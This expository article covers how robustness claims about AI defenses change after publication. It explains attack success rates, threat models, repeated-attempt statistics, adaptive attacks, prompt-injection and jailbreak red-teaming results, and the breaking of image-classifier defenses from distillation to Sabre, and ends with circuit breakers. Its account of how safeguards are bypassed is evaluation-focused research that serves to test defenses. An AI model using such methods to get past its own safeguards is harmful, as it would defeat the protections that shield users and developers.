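# How robustness claims about AI defenses change between the first paper and deployment

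## What a robustness claim says

In machine learning, a robustness claim is a statement, backed by a test, that a defense holds against a stated kind of attacker. A typical claim might be that attackers succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts once a certain filter is in place. Researchers first made such claims about programs that label images, and later about chatbots and agents (language models that can use tools such as a browser or an email account). Many of the claims did not last. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon refuted most published defenses, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing a defense properly. Robustness claims also matter outside research because AI companies build these kinds of defenses into their safeguards (the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that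 protect a deployed model against misuse).

### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. For example, changing the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small to see can make the classifier label it a toaster.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. For example, if a publisher instructs its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, a reader's prompt that gets it to name the murderer is a jailbreak.

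In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, turning the model against the user's intent. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page about tea, and hidden text on the page makes the assistant praise one brand in the summary. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) traces this weakness to the way agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input, with no clear line between them.

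### The parts of a claim

The main number in a robustness claim is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. It means little without several other facts.

The most important part of a robustness claim is the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to want, know and have access to, and with what resources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks in much the same way in its official taxonomy, by goals, capabilities and knowledge. For image classifiers, the limits on an attacker can be exact. If $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one, $x'$ counts as an adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong and $D(x,x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the difference between the two pictures and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. A common limit is that no pixel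 value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They hold attackers to the same limits, so fooling a classifier with a bigger change than the defense was meant to withstand is a useful finding but does not break the defense.

Language models have no natural $\epsilon$. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, which makes it harder to say what a defense should withstand and to compare defenses.

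The threat model includes the attacker's level of access. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals. With the two kinds of black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which either include the model's numerical scores for each possible answer or are limited to the final text or label.

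A robustness claim also depends on the attacker's budget of tries, computing and skilled labor. Slowing an attack is not the same as stopping it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise do not count a defense as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

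The test set can also mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and checked the ten about political activities against OpenAI's policy. One was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed, so a model that answers those two has not failed.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. With an image classifier a wrong label settles it, but with a chatbot the decision usually falls to a judge, often another language model. Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova and colleagues show how the mistakes feed into the result. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

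$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both give way half the time. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system reports 60%. If the same judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the second, it reports 46%. It is right 80% of the time on both, and yet one system looks a good deal safer. There is a worse case, which Rando and colleagues raise: a defense that uses the judge itself as its filter gets a perfect score by construction.

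Finally, a defense has drawbacks, which can be large. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless, so a success rate should be reported with a false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the defense blocks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers had triggered in 42% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, and that a newer version reduced this to 5%. Classifiers that read every message also use computing power on all of them, including the great majority that come from people with no bad intent.

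### How a defense can be "99% effective" and "broken"

When these parts differ, two people can honestly describe the same system in opposite terms. For example, in a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 participants attacked 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To score, an attacker generally had to make an agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against it, but they succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. One person could therefore call it 99.5% effective, while another could call it broken in about a third of the scenarios tested.

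The success rate also depends on the denominator. Across all 13 models, participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The concealment requirement lowers the number of successes, since an agent that did the harmful thing and then mentioned it did not usually count as beaten. The threat model raises it, because attackers saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for, and real attackers seldom have this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

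The attack success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Letting a model reason at length before it answers can also raise or lower the rate. In one evaluation without safeguards, Anthropic (2026) found that such reasoning raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 but lowered it from 4.30% to 3.70% for Claude Opus 5.

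### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, after 100 tries and about 99.3% after 500. On these assumptions, a defense that stops 99% of attempts will almost certainly fail against an attacker who can run automated attempts for a few hours.

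Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, though. A person who fails may learn from it and do better next time. A script that repeats an attack that can't work gains nothing from running it a thousand times, and the company may close the account long before it finishes. The model also resists some requests better than others, which matters even if the attempts at each one are independent.

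An average success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed across requests. For example, a test of 100 forbidden requests might have an average success rate of 1% because every request works 1% of the time, in which case 100 tries at each will unlock about 63 of them. The average is also 1% if one request works every time and the other 99 never do, but then more tries will never unlock a second request. In that case, an attacker who wants the request that works gets it immediately, an attacker who wants a different one never succeeds, and an attacker who would accept any of them needs to go through the list only once.

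Real models fall somewhere in between. Gray Swan also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with stronger prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results:

| Tries | If 1% per try, independent | If 4.7% per try, independent | Claude Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

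The measured rate rises steeply but stays well below what the formula predicts. CAISI found the same pattern when it made 25 attempts at each of five harmful tasks. Average success rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached nearly 100% if every attempt had the same 57% chance of succeeding.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the gap. Using data on 159 harmful requests, they found that the formula works well for individual requests, with the chance that every try fails shrinking exponentially. The average success rate across requests rises much more slowly for most models, because a few requests have tiny success rates and take very many tries to succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this finding to build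 a forecasting method that tries each request 100 times, estimates how the success rates are distributed, and extrapolates. Their forecasts for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on a single try but more successful by the 15th.

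A success rate should be reported with the number of tries allowed, but published comparisons have not always done this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the older one was allowed a single response. In their own experiment, they gave a Llama 2 model unmodified forbidden requests 50 times each, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts an attack as successful only if all $k$ tries work, which measures how reliable the attack is. An attack that works 90% of the time would succeed on all of ten tries only 35% of the time, but it would almost always succeed at least once.

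### Static tests, adaptive attacks and Kerckhoffs's principle

All of these calculations take the attack as given. So does a static test, which runs a defense against a fixed set of attacks collected beforehand. Static tests need few resources and are easy to repeat, but their attacks predate the defense and are not tailored to it. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense under test.

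Image classifiers are the standard example. Many attacks on them use the gradient, which measures how each small change to a picture would shift the classifier's answer. Some defenses scramble the gradient, so these attacks fail and the defense scores well. But the pictures that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who knows about the scrambling can look for them another way. Carlini and colleagues call tests without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

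The difference can be just as large with agents. CAISI tested known prompt injections on an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then ran a red-teaming exercise, an organized attempt to break a system in order to test it. They developed new attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time against the same model. Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retested twelve language-model defenses in 2025.

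A long run of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If 6,000 independent attacks of one kind all fail, the success rate for that kind is below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but the result gives no such limit for other kinds of attack. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, made this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts at prompt injection. He accepted that newer training seems to make such attacks much harder, but still advised against any deployment where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

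Security engineers assume that an attacker knows a system's design and that the defender can keep only a key secret, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883. Carlini and colleagues apply this to machine learning and allow a defense to depend on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Under this principle, testers assume the worst case, but some researchers doubt that the worst case is always the right target. One opposing view that Rando and colleagues record is that layers of imperfect defenses, which only make attacks unlikely to succeed, might be secure enough in practice. That position is reasonable for some harms, but it relies on a claim about how likely attacks are, which needs supporting evidence about real attackers.

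### The stages of a claim

A robustness claim usually first appears in a paper or a company announcement. It may then go through peer review, where other specialists check the work before a conference or journal accepts it. Reuse occurs when other people build on the defense or cite its numbers. An outside attack is a test by people who did not build the defense. A correction is any later change to the claim, whether its makers withdraw it, narrow it or repair the defense. Product use begins when a company includes the defense in a product that customers use. An incident is a failure of the defense during product use, outside any planned test.

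Not every defense passes through all of these stages, and the order varies. Many are never deployed. A company can also deploy a defense before anyone outside the company has attacked it, and the first serious adaptive attack may then come from someone who doesn't intend to publish the result.

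## Defenses for image classifiers, 2015 to 2024

Researchers developed most of today's methods for testing AI defenses through experiments on image classifiers that were small by today's standards. Many used MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny color pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Others used ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand categories. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has altered each one within an agreed limit. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels about 95% of unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy under a competent attack is 0%.

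### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that changes how a classifier trains but leaves its design alone. It works on the softmax, the classifier's last step, which turns the raw score $z_i$ for each possible label into a probability $F_i$:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}.$$

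The number $T$ is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even.

In defensive distillation, the defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training picture. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, on these probabilities instead of the labels. The second network runs at temperature 1 when it is used.

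Papernot and colleagues expected this to flatten the gradient that attackers follow. For a pixel $x_j$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,F_i\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right),$$

and the factor $1/T$ suggests that a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. They assumed that the network would keep this low sensitivity after the temperature went back to 1, though they said the point needed further formal analysis. The gradients they measured were certainly small. At $T=100$, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 for an ordinary network.

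Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with one attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount and stops after 112 changes. For each of 100 pictures per dataset, they tried to make the model assign each of the nine wrong labels, for a total of 900 attempts per model. With distillation at $T=100$, the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and ordinary accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They acknowledged that other kinds of attack might do better, but thought distillation would probably help against those too. They also wrote that it "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers", because they could not see how an attacker who knew about it would adapt.

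*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) showed how to adapt attacks to the defense. A network trained at $T=100$ can cancel the division by 100 by learning raw scores 100 times larger, and this is roughly what happens. The average total size of the scores was 5.8 in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, these large scores go into the softmax undivided. If the top label leads the runner-up by 5 points, as it might in an ordinary network, the runner-up's probability is $e^{-5}$ times the winner's, or a little under 1%. With a lead of 500 points, the ratio is $e^{-500}$, about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Once the top label has probability 1 and all the others have 0, the gradient formula above gives zero for every label. The tiny gradients therefore came from saturated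 probabilities and were not evidence that wrong labels had moved farther away.

Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by $T$ again while computing the attack and made two smaller adjustments. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, but they noted that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

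In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The two reports are compatible because only Carlini and Wagner used an adaptive attack.

A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a more general attack that needed no knowledge of the temperature. They treated the search for an adversarial example as a minimization:

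$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture, $\|\delta\|_p$ its size, $c$ a constant that sets the balance between the two terms, and $f$ an objective that reaches zero when the classifier gives the label the attacker wants. Earlier attacks had mostly used the classifier's own training loss for $f$, and the loss depends on the softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and this familiar choice produced the worst adversarial examples of all. The best one uses the raw scores:

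$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\right).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the raw score of label $i$ and $t$ is the target label, so $f$ measures how far the target's score is below the highest score among the other labels. Because raw scores do not saturate, the gradient does not vanish.

With this objective, the attack found adversarial examples for 100% of the pictures on distilled networks, whether the researchers measured the number of altered pixels, the overall distance or the largest change to any one pixel. Distillation forced somewhat larger changes, though. On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose from 0.33 to 0.60, on a scale where turning one pixel from black to white counts as 1. Carlini and Wagner also made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network that fooled the distilled network too, so an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients.

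Papernot revised the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). A survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), describes the revision as a fix for numerical instabilities in the original. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the revised paper concludes that distillation's most appealing feature is that defenders need not generate adversarial examples themselves. This is a claim about convenience, and is much more modest than the original claim of a 0.45% attack success rate.

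### Ten detection methods, 2017

Because labeling altered images correctly had proved so hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who does not know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has to train a copy on different data.

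Six of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than their makers believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because the attack was stronger than the ones their makers had tried. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of its makers' weak attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger attacks and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures. Another detector wrongly flagged more than 90% of ordinary pictures.

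Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against attacks tailored to them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector was a classifier trained with an extra label for adversarial images. It caught 98.5% of the strong attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored the extra label. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the whole classifier, including that label, they succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than an unprotected network required. Keeping the trained network secret hardly helped, because an attacker who trained a copy on other data still succeeded 98% of the time.

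One detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Its makers had noticed that adversarial digits contained more of certain faint patterns than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the border of the image. MNIST digits are centered, so the edge pixels are nearly always pure black, and the attacks had left traces of grey there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame. On MNIST, an attacker could avoid detection by leaving those patterns unchanged.

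The study also shows that an adaptive attack can easily fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defense. One detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any picture on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the formulation that had worked on other detectors, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial pictures. That formulation mixed quantities of very different sizes, which left the search with no useful direction. They then broke the detector with a different formulation. Defenders who had stopped after the first attempt could have honestly reported that their method withstood an adaptive attack.

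### Obfuscated gradients

The 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, accepted nine defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner retested all nine under the threat model each paper stated. Seven relied on scrambled, or "obfuscated", gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

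A defense can obfuscate gradients in several ways, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had a countermeasure for each:

- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding. A rounded value stays flat and then jumps, so its slope is zero or undefined. The attacker runs the rounding normally but uses a smooth stand-in when calculating the slope, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.
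- Stochastic gradients come from random steps, such as resizing each picture by a random amount. A slope measured on a single random draw is misleading, so the attacker averages over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defenses that process a picture through a long chain of calculations, for example to "clean" it with a model that generates images. The attacker replaces the chain with an approximation or rewrites the problem to avoid it.

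Four of the retests show how far the numbers moved:

| Defense | Dataset | Robust accuracy its makers reported | After the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The researchers behind random resizing considered an attack that covers many random choices at once but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Averaging over the choices was enough to break the defense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner only partly broke Defense-GAN, which redraws each picture with an image generator before classifying it. Their attack succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. They also found adversarial examples that would defeat an ideal version of Defense-GAN every time. Some of these failed against the real version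 only because it redraws pictures imperfectly.

Some of the original papers contained signs that the attacks used to test their defenses were too weak. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model, but only 67% against adversarial images made using a different model. An attacker with full access can also use those images, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much, and the fact that it didn't shows that it was not working properly. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, and an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time even when it may change the image without limit.

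After 2018, more researchers ran adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues retested thirteen newer defenses and bypassed all of them, although most had been published with a claim of adaptive testing. This suggests that a defense's resistance to its own developers' attacks was still weak evidence of robustness.

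### Adversarial training

The two ICLR defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed the idea in 2014. The version that has lasted comes from Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who stated it as a min-max problem. For a classifier with weights $\theta$ and a training loss $\ell$ that is high when the classifier is wrong, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* gives it in essentially this form:

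$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change $\delta$ that raises the classifier's loss most without altering any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. The defender then solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low.

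Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings any pixel that has changed too much back to the limit, and repeats. The classifier then updates its weights on the resulting image. Because this changes the weights, the next round needs a new attack.

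Running this search during training matters because the classifier learns to resist the attacks used in training. If those attacks are weak, it can score well in training without resisting stronger ones. Thermometer encoding, for example, was combined with adversarial training, but used an attack that worked poorly against the encoding. The model's accuracy was 80% against that attack but only 30% against a better one, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The other surviving ICLR defense, cascade adversarial training, used one-step attacks, which need less computation, for part of its training. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.015 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, it kept about 15% accuracy, compared with more than 70% for the method of Madry and colleagues.

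The claim that survived was also narrow. At the larger limit of 0.031, about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, the retest measured 47% robust accuracy for the Madry model on CIFAR-10, so the attacks succeeded on more than half of the pictures. This did not contradict what Madry and colleagues had claimed. Their claim did not cover larger changes or changes of another kind. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner cite evidence that a model trained only against small changes to every pixel has limited protection under other measures of distance, and that adversarial training had been difficult on ImageNet. Later testers could lower the claimed accuracy slightly but had no hidden assumption to overturn, perhaps because the claim came with a dataset, a limit and a strong attack.

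### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The retests up to 2020 depended on a few specialists who designed a new attack for each defense. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a test that anyone could run. It combines several white-box and black-box attacks and has no settings to choose, so testers can't accidentally weaken it. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of that name, reports that in a large study AutoAttack gave more accurate, usually lower, robustness figures than the original publications for almost all of the defenses covered.

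RobustBench accepts only defenses that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimization loop when they classify a picture. These rules closely match the three forms of obfuscated gradients. They exclude defenses whose robustness a standard attack would overestimate, though they could in principle exclude a good defense too.

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against changes to pixel values of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. It and the other newest entries dated from 2024. The Madry model had 44.04%, about three points below its score in the 2018 retest. Several published defenses did much worse, including one that ICLR accepted for 2020, at 0.26%, and one from a major computer-vision conference in 2019, at 0.28%. Those two were hardly better than a classifier with no defense.

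The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. It still uses adversarial training, but with a much larger network and 300 million additional synthetic images. Without an attack, it labels 93.68% of images correctly, slightly fewer than an ordinary classifier. From their study of how robustness grows with model size, data and computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues project that it will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best models are often very large ones that industrial labs trained on big budgets. Progress is slower on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

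Developers could design defenses around a standard test because it is static. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the leading model, scores 75.28% on AutoAttack and would rank first on that score alone, but it ranks second because attacks that use BPDA lower its accuracy to 73.10%. A model defended with k-Winners-Take-All fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% under further attacks, and a different model with the same defense kept only 0.16% under an adaptive evaluation.

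### Sabre, 2024

By 2024 researchers had the standard attacks, the leaderboard and published advice on testing. That year the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top computer security conferences, accepted a paper by Diallo and Patras on a defense called Sabre. Sabre filters each input to remove adversarial noise and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it was three times as robust as the best earlier work and cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. That would mean a robust accuracy of 89%, about 15 points above the leaderboard's best score in 2026.

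In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the Sabre paper's results were impossible. The paper reported about 92.66% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.5$, but an attacker allowed changes that large can turn every picture into the same grey square, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. It also reported higher accuracy on a set of spoken commands under attack (up to 95.68%) than without one (83.57%). GPT-4 identified both problems when Carlini gave it parts of the paper and a list of testing guidelines, and he then checked its answers himself.

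Diallo and Patras replied that generative models should not judge research papers. They attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre's filter, which removes more noise when there is more of it. They accepted the theory behind the grey-square argument but said it did not guarantee that any attack would find such changes. This was a substantial concession, because a robustness claim should cover changes an attacker could make, including those that a particular attack misses.

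The dispute over Sabre was also about what an adaptive attack is. The Sabre paper described the defense as nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones. Diallo and Patras explained that they had meant choosing the most effective attack for each input, possibly from several existing ones, and that they had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They had compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense from 2019 that the 2020 retest had broken. They knew about the break but did not mention it in the paper or try a similar attack on Sabre. They replied that they had included ME-Net only as a benchmark and had not meant to present it as secure.

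Carlini then found that one line of the evaluation code caused the high scores. It wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique from 2018 that gives an attacker a usable gradient when the real one is missing. Sabre's filter already had a good gradient, so BPDA replaced it with a much worse one and severely weakened the attack. After Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and then to 0% when he ran the attack for 100 steps instead of 7. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

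By Carlini's account, Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result and released a modified version that rounded the inputs before filtering them. The paper had not described this step, but they said it had always been part of the defense and was too minor to mention. They had written their own smooth rounding function to preserve a gradient, but its slope mistakenly had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so an attack that followed it moved away from the adversarial examples.

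This time Carlini broke the defense by adding a BPDA wrapper, again with a one-line change. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image, although he had to train a model himself because Diallo and Patras had not supplied one. On MNIST, where the new version of Sabre turned every pixel fully black or fully white, the attack succeeded on 21% of images. A 2017 study had reported only 13% against this kind of rounding with no other defense. When Carlini made the rounding finer, the attack again succeeded every time, which suggests that the rounding had supplied all of the protection.

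Two more rounds followed within about a month. In late May 2024 Diallo and Patras released new code and a trained CIFAR-10 model that seemed to have 90% robust accuracy. The code rounded its inputs at another point, which made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini skipped the rounding while computing the attack, restored it for the final test, and cut robust accuracy to 0% on the day the model came out. On June 4 Diallo and Patras released a version without rounding and said it matched the original experiments, although they had earlier called rounding a necessary part of the defense. The standard attack raised this version's accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of the attack's steps, and accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

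Most of this history comes from Carlini, who was a party to the dispute. The reply he prints in full addresses his criticisms of the original evaluation but not the later breaks. He says that Diallo and Patras were unwilling to check the adversarial examples he sent them for the fourth version. Still, each break is a tiny published change to code that Diallo and Patras had released, so anyone with the code and models can repeat it. Correcting the test was enough to overturn the original result, without a new kind of attack.

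### Use in products

The published tests do not show that any company put one of these defenses into a product. Researchers ran the tests on benchmark datasets, under conditions they controlled. Papernot and colleagues used driverless cars as an example of the danger and described distilled networks as more suitable for security-sensitive settings, but they tested no deployed system. Industrial labs have trained some of the strongest models on the leaderboard, which shows commercial interest in the research but not that customers use those models. Carlini wrote in 2024 that production systems now depend on the robustness of the models inside them, but he named none that used Sabre or any of the earlier defenses. He worried that reviewers who could not tell 90% robustness from 0% on simple datasets would do no better with complex products.

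## Circuit breakers and other defenses inside the model

A chatbot defense called circuit breakers went from paper to product within weeks, unlike the image defenses. Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced it in June 2024 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They came from Gray Swan, Carnegie Mellon University and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

### How circuit breakers work

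Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called a representation. Ordinary safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests but leaves intact the representations the model would use to write a harmful answer, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still make the model use them. Circuit breakers change those representations, so a model that starts a harmful answer fails to continue it coherently, often producing gibberish.

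The method needs two sets of training text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. They removed samples that closely resembled requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they planned to use for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and material meant to prevent excessive refusals. For Meta's Llama 3, it also contains examples of correct refusals.

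Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so training it on a request with a harmful answer might only activate the refusal. Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the request and keep the answer. The training then acts on the model's internal processing after it has failed to refuse.

During training, they compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. For a harmful text $x_s$, the rerouting loss is

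$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\text{cb}}(x_s))\big),$$

where $r_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's representation and $r_{\text{cb}}$ is the new one. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a representation had only two numbers, training might turn $(3,4)$ into $(4,-3)$, which is just as long but has no component in the old direction. The loss is then zero, and pushing the representation further around earns nothing.

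For a harmless text $x_r$, the retain loss is the distance between the two representations:

$$L_r = \lVert r_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\text{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

This penalizes any change to the model's handling of harmless text. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$L = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. All of the weight is on rerouting at the start, and the two losses have equal weight by the end. Training took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

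This training includes no attacks, which is its main difference from adversarial training. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a defender can't list every input that might lead to a harmful answer but can cover the harmful answers. But when they trained models on single categories of harm, such as cybercrime, protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training data.

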